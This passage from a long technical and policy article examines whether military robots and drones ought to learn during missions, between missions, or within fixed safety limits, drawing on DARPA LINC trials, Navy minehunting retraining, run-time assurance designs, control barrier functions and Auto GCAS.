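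Lupu and colleagues trained the smaller network on 20 minutes of driving in a test yard that imitates the surface of Mars. On two slopes there, the camera features cut the average error from 13 centimetres to 6.1 over five runs each. Both versions were learning as they drove, so the improvement came from training before the run. Another test comes closer to measuring the value of learning in the field. The researchers repeatedly slowed the right track by 70 per cent without signalling the change to the controller. The error was 10.2 centimetres with no adaptation, 7.9 with simple adaptation and 7.0 with the trained features, whose training had not included that floor. Adaptation reduced the error by at most 31 per cent, less than the 53 per cent that prior training achieved on the slopes.

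O'Connell and colleagues argued in 2022 that no real robot could retrain its entire network as fast as its control loop runs, and that the changed network might produce unpredictable commands and make the aircraft unstable. The later *Learning on the Fly* quadcopter retrains its control network in flight, but only every five seconds, while Neural-Fly runs its loop 50 times a second. Retraining every five seconds is fast enough to adapt to a steady wind or a heavier battery, but too slow for a rotor that has just lost a blade.

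### Finding a new way to move

Some damage makes a robot's old way of moving useless, even if its coefficients are adjusted. A six-legged robot that has lost a leg, for example, needs a different walk. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) let such a robot find one by trial and error. The French defence procurement agency helped fund the work.

Learning to walk from scratch would take a robot hours, so a simulator did most of the searching beforehand. It tested millions of walks on a simulated, undamaged robot and kept about 13,000, each the best it had found for a particular pattern of leg use, such as relying heavily on the front legs or barely using the middle left one. The result was a map from patterns of leg use to expected speed.

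When the real robot slows down, it picks a promising walk from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed with a depth camera. It then updates the predicted speeds of that walk and similar ones. If a walk that relies on the missing leg fails, the robot lowers its predictions for similar walks without trying each one. It stops when it has found a walk at least 90 per cent as fast as the highest speed it still predicts for any other.

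Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in four ways, including removing one leg and then two. A standard hand-designed walk moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged robot at only about 0.04. After trial and error, the damaged robot reached between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the damage. It typically needed eight attempts and 66 seconds, though one run in twenty took more than 134 seconds. The researchers did 40 runs for each kind of damage, far more than in most robot trials.

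This is an old result on a small laboratory robot, but it remains a clear example of a machine recovering from damage without a diagnosis or a plan written for that damage. The recovery also depended heavily on preparation. The robot found its new walk among 13,000 that the designers' simulator had already produced, much as a frozen network draws on its training. In the field, it learned which of those walks still worked.

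A walking robot that falls during an eight-second trial can get up and try again. A quadcopter that loses control 60 metres up hits the ground in about three and a half seconds. If each experiment had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft, eight experiments would destroy it about a third of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, "reset-free" trial and error, which also begins with a map computed in advance. This method is more practical outside a laboratory because nobody has to return the robot to its starting point between trials, but it doesn't reduce the damage from a fall.

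### How LINC performed on real vehicles

LINC's first trials took place in 2023 at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Lupu and colleagues entered the tracked Army robot, which a person drove by joystick. Software inferred where the driver wanted to go, a planner chose a safe path, and the adaptive controller followed it. The team left out the camera features, so the controller re-estimated only how each track responded to commands.

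In one exercise, a driver steered the robot through a winding corridor about 90 centimetres wide while the testers secretly weakened its tracks. With the system on, the robot's forward speed matched its target 42 per cent more closely, and its turning speed 19 per cent more closely. After a short adjustment, the driver could hardly notice the weakened tracks.

Those percentages overstate what learning achieved. The robot moved about 2.5 times more slowly with the system on, because the software prioritized safety. Lupu and colleagues also compared the assisted robot with the speeds its planner requested, but the unassisted robot with the speeds the driver requested. The planner's commands are easier for the controller to follow when they call for gentle movements. None of the four runs of each exercise separated the effect of learning from the effect of slowing down.

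DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes a more striking example from Sandia. High winds had damaged a robot's treads, and it finished an uphill course by positioning its body like a sail so the wind helped push it. DARPA called this a pleasant surprise. It illustrates what supporters hope for, since no programmer would have listed sailing as a skill for a tracked robot. But it is one anecdote without measurements, and a commander might be less pleased by unexpected behavior from an armed vehicle.

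The next tests used boats. Aurora Flight Sciences (2024), a Boeing company working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested its LINC controller on the Charles River in Boston. In one scenario, as an uncrewed boat passed through a virtual Suez Canal, the team simultaneously disabled a thruster and raised a sail by remote control to catch the wind. Aurora Flight Sciences reported that a conventional controller failed and the adaptive one quickly regained control. Tech Briefs' *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests* describes a similar result in a simulated resupply at sea with failed thrusters, simulated forces between the two boats, and a bucket dragging in the water. A thruster also wore out on its own during testing, which supports DARPA's claim that such events are ordinary.

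Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* gives the most recent figures, from late 2025. A 1.5-metre boat and a 5-metre boat had to keep a steady position relative to each other despite wind, thruster failures and simulated suction between their hulls. According to Aurora, a person steering without help stayed in the safe zone 63 per cent of the time. When the software compensated for hazards, that rose to 82 per cent, and recovery after a hazard was 34 per cent faster. The corresponding figures were 94 per cent and 61 per cent when the person only set the speed and position and the software steered.

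The 2025 trial compared the learning system with a human at the controls. Holding a boat in position against wind is tiring and repetitive, so a fixed autopilot might also have done it better than a person. The 2024 trial is better evidence for learning because its baseline was a conventional controller, but Aurora described the outcome without giving error figures. Aurora also did not report how many runs the 2025 trial included.

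Saab and Purdue University have since worked on sea vessels under LINC, and Peraton Labs won a $9.3 million contract for ground vehicles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2023). Aurora planned another demonstration for summer 2026. DARPA had intended the final phase to use a military system at realistic speeds. The trials described above involved small robots and boats no longer than 5 metres, so they do not show whether the same methods would work on a truck at 60 kilometres per hour.

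They also leave out the most important alternative, a frozen network with a memory. O'Connell and colleagues argue that a controller trained for a wide range of conditions is less precise in each of them. The RAPTOR quadcopter controller weakens that objection, since it came within 2 centimetres of a specialist controller's accuracy without changing its weights. Frozen software also has a longer record in difficult conditions. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), a controller trained before use drove two four-legged robots through four one-hour missions in a DARPA underground competition, with no failures.

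Adaptive controllers can fail in ways that fixed ones do not. *Neural L1 Adaptive Control of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2024) reports a test in which a small car followed a circle at walking pace. One of the adaptive controllers held the path at first, but became unstable after about 17 seconds and drove the car off it. The controller was correcting for errors that its own corrections had helped to create. Simulation would probably have caught this failure, but a vehicle that adapts to something new is operating outside the cases its designers simulated.

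### Rehearsing before acting

Supporters argue that the vehicle can do its trial and error in simulation, where mistakes use computing time but don't destroy aircraft. Once the vehicle has updated its model of its own behaviour, it can test actions in the model and carry out only the one that looks safest. The quadcopter could simulate a steep turn with a rotor at 85 per cent, predict that it would lose height, and choose a wider turn.

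The Sandia robot did this with a planner that used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. Lupu and colleagues gave the planner the re-estimated track response, so it searched with a model of the damaged robot. The robot avoided the corridor walls, though slowly. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems* (2024) reports further work on this kind of planning, including a tracked-vehicle experiment that drew on the LINC team's software.

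Rehearsal works only as well as the model. The quadcopter's model includes the weak rotor because the weakness has already affected the flight. The arm holding the rotor has also cracked and will snap at full power, but the model leaves this out because nothing in the flight so far has revealed it. The planner might therefore recommend full power with confidence. Testing the arm gently would provide information, but it would be another experiment on the real aircraft, with some of the risk that rehearsal was supposed to avoid.

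DARPA suggested keeping several models and quickly discarding those that don't match the vehicle's behaviour. This helps if one of the models includes a cracked arm. Otherwise the designers face a version of McCarthy's problem, because they have to think of the right kinds of model instead of the right responses. This is still an improvement, because a rotor can behave in far fewer ways than there are causes for its behaviour.

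### Learning to recognise and to decide

Nearly all these successes concern movement, because predictions about movement are easy to check. The quadcopter predicts how it will tilt, and a fiftieth of a second later its gyroscopes measure what happened. Ten minutes of flight gives it 30,000 corrections without human help.

Object recognition rarely comes with such a check. If the image network labels a truck as a boulder, the camera does not later provide the correct label. The aircraft could fly closer or view the object from several angles, but both take time, and the same network has to interpret the new pictures. Lupu and colleagues avoided the problem by using the camera only to predict how the ground would affect the tracks, which the robot could check by driving over it.

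Striveworks (2026), a company that sells software for maintaining AI models, says it kept target-identification models accurate on several Navy vessels by retraining them within hours. It gives no accuracy figures and does not say whether the retraining happened on board. Retraining that takes hours is also better suited to a long voyage than to a quadcopter with twenty minutes of battery.

Tactics are harder still to learn alone. Suppose the quadcopter approaches the bridge from the north and gets its photographs. It may have chosen well, or the defenders may have been looking elsewhere. One mission gives only one result, and an opponent who notices the route can adapt before the next flight. To rehearse, the quadcopter would need a model of the enemy, and a few minutes in the air provide almost no data for building one.

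The case for learning during the mission is therefore strongest for the problem in the quadcopter's rotor and weakest for identifying what is on the bridge. If the aircraft misclassifies a truck as a boulder, the error usually goes uncorrected until a person looks at the pictures, in most cases after the aircraft has landed.

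## The case for learning between missions

When an analyst sees in the landed quadcopter's photographs that the "boulder" by the bridge is a truck, she supplies the correct label that the aircraft lacked. Supporters of learning between missions want such corrections to reach the next aircraft in a tested software update. They differ from supporters of fixed behaviour mainly in wanting that update within days rather than years.

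Working on the ground lets engineers combine data from many aircraft. Suppose a new kind of jamming affects one flight in ten, and engineers need 30 recordings of it to train a reliable response. One aircraft flying once a day would take 300 days to collect them, while a fleet of 100 would take three days.

### From recording to rollback

The cycle begins with the flight recorder, which has to store the pictures, sensor readings and motor commands along with the software version number. An engineer who doesn't know which version misidentified a truck can't tell whether a later version has already fixed the problem.

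Most of a recording is useless for training, so engineers select frames where the network's confidence was low, where its output changed from one moment to the next, or where an operator overruled it. This misses mistakes the network made with high confidence, so a careful team adds a random sample to catch some of them.

People then label the remaining pictures. At 30 seconds a picture, four analysts would need about a working week to label 20,000 and half a day to label 2,000. Unfamiliar objects take longer. An analyst may have to wait for a diver to confirm that a shape on the seabed was a mine.

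Engineers retrain the network on a mix of old and new pictures, because a network trained only on new data can lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They check for this with regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change. Suppose the new version recognises 95 per cent of trucks under camouflage nets, up from 60, but only 88 per cent of boats, down from 97. An average score would hide the loss, and a unit about to patrol a river should probably keep the old version.

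Once a version passes, the release team signs it. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key to make a signature. The aircraft carries a matching public key and rejects any file that fails the check, so an enemy who breaks into the radio link cannot load their own version. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies could comply by keeping the signing key themselves, though a contractor could then no longer send out an overnight fix alone.

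Engineers monitor the network after distributing it. Monitoring software from the company Fiddler AI tracks changes in image embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces from each picture. If the lists from this week's flights differ greatly from those of the training pictures, the vehicle is probably meeting something new, and engineers can look at the pictures responsible. This detects distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use, before anyone has labelled the new pictures. But a shift in the numbers may be harmless, and a new type of mine that looks like a rock from the training pictures may cause no shift.

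If the new version performs worse, the unit rolls back to the previous one, which the aircraft should keep in storage. Rolling back also brings back the weakness the update was meant to fix.

### Project AMMO

The best-documented military example is the US Navy's search for underwater mines. Navy vehicles photograph the seabed, and software separates possible mines from fishing traps and other clutter. The software becomes less reliable as waters and enemy tactics change. In autumn 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, hired five companies to build tools for retraining and redeploying the software's models under Project AMMO, according to ExecutiveBiz. All five companies later moved into production.

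The most quoted result comes from a naval exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update a model fell by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Latent AI, one of the five companies, describes an 18-fold reduction. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, from Domino Data Lab, another of the five, gives separate times for retraining and deployment. A case study, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives longer times for both.

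| Account | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily | 6 months per update | A few days |
| Latent AI | Months | Days, 18 times faster |
| Domino | 12 months to retrain, 6 months to deploy | 6 days for each |
| *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab* | 12 months to retrain, 6 months to deploy | 2 weeks for each |

A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves about five and a half days, and an 18-fold cut leaves ten days. If deployment begins only when retraining ends, the total is 12 days by Domino's figures and four weeks by the case study's. Most of these numbers come from companies with a product to sell, but even the longest time is far shorter than 18 months.

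The update times don't measure how many more mines the retrained models found. They also leave out the time spent labelling if the clock starts only once labelled pictures are ready. According to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), the Navy has since paid for more work and is extending the project beyond mines, which suggests that it was satisfied.

Most of the original 12 months of retraining was probably spent getting pictures off the vehicles, labelling them and moving them between classified systems, since an image network doesn't need a year of computing. Deployment also takes some engineering, because the model has to fit the vehicle's small computer. Latent AI says its tools made the model run four times faster and use 20 per cent less power.

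Approval can also take longer than the engineering. In September 2026, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ordered a single process for authorising counter-drone equipment that had already passed its tests, to cut approval "from months to days or weeks", as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports. The order covers only counter-drone systems, but it is good evidence that a finished product can wait months for permission. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That rule leaves open whether retraining a network counts as such a change.

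### Updating combat aircraft

Combat aircraft are a harder case, because a faulty update can crash one. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that engineers rebuilt so that experimental software could fly it, with a pilot aboard who can take over. DARPA reported in 2024 that its team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

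So engineers can change the most sensitive software on a fighter repeatedly within a year. But the engineers who did this were working on one aircraft at a test base, with its developers nearby and a safety pilot in the cockpit. A squadron with dozens of uncrewed jets would have none of these advantages. A count of changed lines also doesn't measure how long each change took to test.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside crewed fighters. Newsinfo.ru's Russian-language article *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* reports that the service plans to have at least 500 by 2032. General Atomics and Anduril compete to build the airframes, and six companies develop the autonomy software. Separating the two contracts should let the Air Force replace the software or its supplier without replacing the aircraft. It also adds testing, because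 each round of updates would need 12 sets of regression tests if all six companies' software had to run on both airframes. The arrangement makes fast updates possible, but it is not evidence that they are happening.

### How much delay costs

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the enemy changes his method every T days, and an update takes L days from the first appearance of a new method to the installation of software that handles it. Then:

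share of time out of date = L / T, or 1 if L is greater than T

If T is 28 days, which is not extreme for the drone war in Ukraine, an update that takes 14 days leaves the software out of date half the time. One that takes 180 days leaves it permanently out of date, because each new version deals with a method that the enemy has already dropped. The seemingly minor differences among press accounts of Project AMMO could therefore determine whether its updates are useful. Defense Daily's figure of about five and a half days would leave the software out of date 20 per cent of the time, Domino's 12 days would leave it out of date 43 per cent of the time, and the case study's four weeks would leave it out of date all the time.

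The formula assumes that the enemy keeps a regular schedule. If his changes come at random, averaging one every T days, the software is up to date only when he has changed nothing in the last L days, and the share becomes:

share of time out of date = 1 − e^(−L/T)

This gives 39 per cent for a 14-day update and 63 per cent for a 28-day one, so the result no longer changes abruptly where L reaches T. For a 180-day update, it makes no practical difference.

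An enemy may also have no reason to change his method while it still works. If an update takes L days to defeat his method and he then takes M days to find a new one, the time between his changes is T = L + M, and the software is out of date for L / (L + M) of the time. With M at 14 days, the software is out of date 93 per cent of the time if an update takes 180 days, half the time if it takes 14 days, and 28 per cent of the time if it takes five and a half. Faster updates still help, but they also make the enemy change more often, which cancels part of the gain.

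Out-of-date software can still complete missions. Suppose the quadcopter completes 80 per cent of its missions with current software and 50 per cent with old software. With T at 28, the first formula gives an average completion rate of 65 per cent for a 14-day update and 74 per cent for a five-and-a-half-day update.

By the same figures, two extra days of testing would lose about two missions in every hundred, which is worth accepting if the testing sometimes catches a version that would crash aircraft. If the enemy changes every seven days, those two days would lose about nine missions in a hundred, and commanders will press much harder to skip the extra testing.

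### What the Pentagon requires

Since January 2023, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) has required testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three officials must also verify before fielding that tests have shown the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Any change after the initial operational tests needs appropriate retesting.

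The department did not define "rapidly" in days, so a programme with a six-month cycle could claim to comply. The rule also covers what the software can do, but does not require anyone to use that capability regularly. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, including the scouting quadcopter and any minehunting vehicle that carries no weapon.

The rule may since have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The memorandum does not call for dropping the reprogramming requirement, and its emphasis on faster adoption favours keeping it. The greater worry is that speed might displace testing. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US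 senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing.

Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, contractors should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion in future purchases, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Because the 30 days run from a model's release, they don't limit how long a lesson from the field may take to reach a vehicle. The strategy's demand for feedback on field experiments "within days not years", followed by fast updates, is more relevant here.

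The strategy also created a board that meets monthly to remove barriers and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The barriers it targets include testing, certification and authorisations to operate, which are the official permissions to run software on military networks. For learning between missions, faster authorisation shortens L at little risk, but dropping regression tests removes the main reason for changing the software on the ground.

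In September 2026, the department followed with an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software". According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, the instruction deals mostly with control over changes. A person must review and approve any change an AI tool writes to safety-critical code. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and must keep monitoring an AI system's performance in operation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that AI-written code, including automated tests, needs the same review as code written by hand, or a similar one.

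Neither report mentions a deadline for updates. The approval rule also covers code that an AI tool writes, but it is unclear whether the new weights of a retrained image network count as such code. The record-keeping would still help with updates, since engineers need to know which data went into a bad version to find out what went wrong.

### When data or updates cannot get through

A one-way attack drone destroys itself and its recorder at the end of a successful flight, but supporters of learning between missions say it can stream its sensor readings while it flies. Sending fifty sensor values ten times a second takes only about 16,000 bits per second, which a modest radio can carry, although video needs far more.

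Jamming that blocks the drone's commands may also block the data it sends back. Engineers would then receive complete records from the easy flights and broken ones from the flights they most need to understand. If they discarded the broken records, they would train the next version only on flights where nothing went wrong. They can still map the jammers from when and where each signal stopped, and a second aircraft watching from a distance could record how the first one behaved, but neither method would recover what the lost drone's camera saw in its last seconds.

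Even when updates exist, they cannot reach a vehicle that stays out of contact. During a 90-day voyage by a ship such as Defiant, an enemy who changes every 28 days would change three times. Even a working link may be too slow. An image network with 25 million weights is about 800 million bits, which a radio can deliver in 13 minutes at a million bits per second. An underwater acoustic link at 1,000 bits per second would need nine days. The tiny RAPTOR controller would take just over a minute on the same acoustic link, so designers can make updates practical by keeping the network small or by changing only part of it.

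Units near the front could also do the retraining themselves. A ship that recovers its own underwater vehicles could label their pictures, retrain overnight and load the result in the morning, all without a link to shore. Striveworks claims to have done something close to this on Navy vessels. The January strategy calls for more computing power with forward forces. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the project, which Hegseth launched on 30 September, will test a way of buying equipment that connects operators directly with developers and manufacturers.

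Forward retraining also has drawbacks. If ten units each release a version every week, 40 versions exist after a month, and engineers can infer little about one version from tests of another. A small unit may also lack the old test data needed to detect a lost skill. Engineers at home could supply a standard set of regression tests and refuse to sign any version that fails them, but the unit would then need to contact them before each release. Forward units also cannot help a vehicle that is under the ice or behind enemy lines, so supporters of learning during the mission have the better argument in those cases.

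### When the update is bad

A faulty update that passes its tests goes to all 100 quadcopters, whereas learning in flight might ruin only one. The usual answer is staged release, in which a few aircraft fly the new version before the rest receive it.

If five aircraft each make two flights a day for two days, the unit gets 20 trial flights. A fault that occurs on 10 per cent of flights has an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs on 1 per cent of flights has only an 18 per cent chance. Finding rare faults this way takes hundreds of flights, and every day of trials adds to L for the waiting aircraft.

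Staged release can still make a considerably higher chance of a bad update acceptable. In the earlier example, learning gained the equivalent of five aircraft, which justified at most a 5 per cent chance of losing all 100. If staging confines nine out of ten bad updates to the first five aircraft, the average loss from a bad update falls from 100 aircraft to 14.5, and the acceptable chance of a bad update rises to about 34 per cent.

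That calculation depends on the trial flights resembling the later ones. A version that miscalculates the aircraft's height only over snow will pass a trial in July and go out to the whole fleet. Once the first snowstorm exposes the fault, the unit can roll back the aircraft on the ground, but those already in the air still have to land with the faulty version.

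## The case for learning within fixed safety limits

Supporters of fixed safety limits would give an aircraft a second, much simpler program with its own height sensor. This program would make the aircraft climb whenever it sank below 20 metres, whatever the main software commanded, so it would still protect the aircraft if a new version of the main software misjudged height over snow. Testers would verify the small program and the climb it triggers. The main software could then learn in flight, or receive an overnight update containing undiscovered mistakes, without flying the aircraft into the ground.

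### The Simplex design

The idea came from engineers who wanted to replace control software without shutting the machine down. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, described a design for changing software safely while a system runs. One of them, Lui Sha, applied it to aerospace in 2001 and called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, recount. A Simplex system has four parts:

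- The unverified controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. It can be a learner, and testers don't have to understand how it works.
- The verified backup is simple and unambitious. On the quadcopter, it might level the aircraft, stop it and descend slowly.
- The monitor reads the sensors and calculates whether the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over now.
- The switching rule gives control to the backup just before the answer becomes no, and returns it once there is a comfortable margin.

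The monitor has to predict a crash early enough to prevent it. A quadcopter 30 metres up and descending at 20 metres per second is already too low to stop if it can slow by only 5 metres per second each second, because it needs 40 metres. The switching rule also needs separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back, or the two controllers could alternate many times a second.

A common way to make software reliable is to have several teams write different versions and compare their outputs. According to Foo's summary, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that this diversity matters less than having one simple, reliable component protect the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, described such a system as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

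Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers should check that a monitor can detect trouble, and a backup can deal with it, in every condition where the learning system is allowed to operate. Where either is missing, designers must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition.

Damage makes it harder to rely on a backup controller. Suppose the quadcopter's learning controller has detected that the front-left rotor has lost 15 per cent of its thrust, while the backup is still using a model with a healthy rotor. In an emergency, the aircraft would switch to the controller with the less accurate model. Designers can avoid this problem by making the backup a robust controller.

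### Barrier functions

A switch gives full control to one controller or the other, whereas barrier functions restrict the learner gradually as it approaches a limit. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, presents safety as a counterpart to stability. A stable machine settles into a desired state, while a safe one never leaves a permitted set of states.

Designers describe that set with a function h(x), where x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The function is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The guard accepts a command only if:

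rate of change of h ≥ −α × h(x)

Here α is a positive number that the designers choose. Suppose h is the distance to a fence in metres, α is 0.5 per second, and the vehicle can change speed almost instantly. It may approach at up to 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres away, 5 metres per second at 10 metres, and 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre. Even if the learner always approaches as fast as the rule allows, the distance follows h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt), so the vehicle never reaches the fence. If the learner commands a higher speed, the guard substitutes the nearest permitted command.

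The guarantee has a condition attached. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (2025) gives the formal definition, under which h counts as a barrier function only if the vehicle always has at least one available command that satisfies the rule. Distance alone fails this test for a heavy vehicle, which cannot stop the moment it reaches the fence. Its designers have to subtract the stopping distance:

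h = distance to boundary − speed × delay − speed² / (2 × braking)

A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking. The guard must therefore override the learner 50 metres before the boundary. If damage halves the braking, the vehicle needs 80 metres to brake and 90 in total. A guard still set for full braking would act at 50 metres, and the vehicle would cross the boundary at about 14 metres per second and stop 40 metres beyond it.

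The barrier rule fails for the same reason. Ignoring the delay, full braking with working brakes shortens the calculated stopping distance as fast as the vehicle approaches the boundary, so h stays constant. With brakes at half strength, the vehicle travels 20 metres in a second while the calculated stopping distance shrinks by only 10, so h falls even under full braking. Once h reaches zero, no available command can satisfy the rule. The proof is still correct, but only for a vehicle with working brakes.

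*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to vehicles whose motion departs from the designers' equations. Designers can also build in a safety margin, but they have to decide how large an error it should cover, and a contingency they did not list can exceed any margin they choose.

### Guards on fighter aircraft

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots who black out, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's path with stored terrain data. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

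Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the collision avoidance system made over 1,600 automatic recoveries in more than 141 hours of flight tests. Testers also flew low over the desert to check for unnecessary activations, because pilots would soon lose patience with a system that kept interrupting them.

The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS in late 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, a Lockheed Martin executive says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent is a developer's estimate, but the saves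 are actual events and make a good case for simple guards.

They are weaker evidence for guarding a learner. A pilot might trigger the system once in a career, but a learner could trigger it on every flight. If a guard fails once in 1,000 activations, a learner that triggers it ten times per flight would get past it about once every 100 flights.

Lockheed Martin built the system to stop pilots from crashing undamaged aircraft. AFRL acknowledges that it also relies on satellite positioning and a terrain database. The scouting quadcopter has lost its satellite signal and some of its thrust, so a similar guard would lack the quadcopter's position and an accurate figure for how steeply it can climb. Small size is less of an obstacle, since *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) reports flight tests on a small uncrewed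 aircraft.

A guard can also be ready before the information it needs is available. AFRL says its system for preventing both ground and mid-air collisions performed well in flight tests in 2017, but the Air Force could not field it without a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual guard on the X-62A, a rebuilt F-16. A human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force in 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024.

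Their software repeatedly simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It took the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, m, and blended the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × m)

The setting β determines how early the guard intervenes. If β is 0.1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 30, 37 per cent at a margin of 10, and full control at a margin of zero.

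The aircraft stayed within its height and area limits but exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height limits, and the guard intervened relatively far above the permitted floor. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on this model, although they cite theoretical work that supports using simplified models.

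### Learning controllers under guard

Safety systems have less of a track record with machines that learn than with pilots. In April 2026, an AI agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a crewed aircraft in eight flights, with safety systems in place, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. The article does not report any learning in flight. It describes an agent that used live infrared data to steer, which a network that has stopped learning can also do.

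*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) describes a design with built-in limits on the network's influence. A conventional controller flies the aircraft, the network adds a correction of limited size, and a safety filter restricts how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The mathematical analysis relates the network's permissible error to how strong the conventional controller must be to contain it. The design would also suit a network that kept learning during use, but this network's training ends beforehand.

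More flight evidence may come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's safe autonomy group. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) lists contributing engineers who have worked on moving learning-based controllers from simulation to flight tests and on comparing guards during training.

The boats in DARPA's LINC programme adapted while operating, but in the late-2025 trial they still spent 6 per cent of their time outside the safe zone with the software steering. That is a good result for a controller, but a fixed safety limit is supposed to prevent every crossing. The published evidence therefore supports fixed limits and learning systems separately much better than it supports the two combined.

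### A standard for approval

Regulators and manufacturers have at least agreed on how to describe such a system. In 2021 the international standards body ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying a complex function before use. Its appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot, a neural network for adaptive flight control, and Auto GCAS.

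Under the standard, a manufacturer can upgrade the unverified function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. That would also help with learning between missions, which requires quick approval of each new version. However, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, one of whom works for the FAA, the monitor, switch and backup must meet the same assurance level that the function they guard would have required. If the learning function flies the aircraft, those three parts must therefore meet the strictest requirements. Testing is still demanding, but it covers much smaller programs.

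The guard also has to be independent of the system it guards. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan will fit Auto GCAS to all its F-16Vs by 2028, following public pressure after a January crash. The air force thinks a computer failure may have caused it. If a guard runs on the same computer, or depends on its outputs, it could fail when the computer does.

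ASTM cautions that its framework will not suit every use. The standard is good evidence that engineers know how to specify a guard, but it contains no data on how often guards work.

### Deciding when to trust a network

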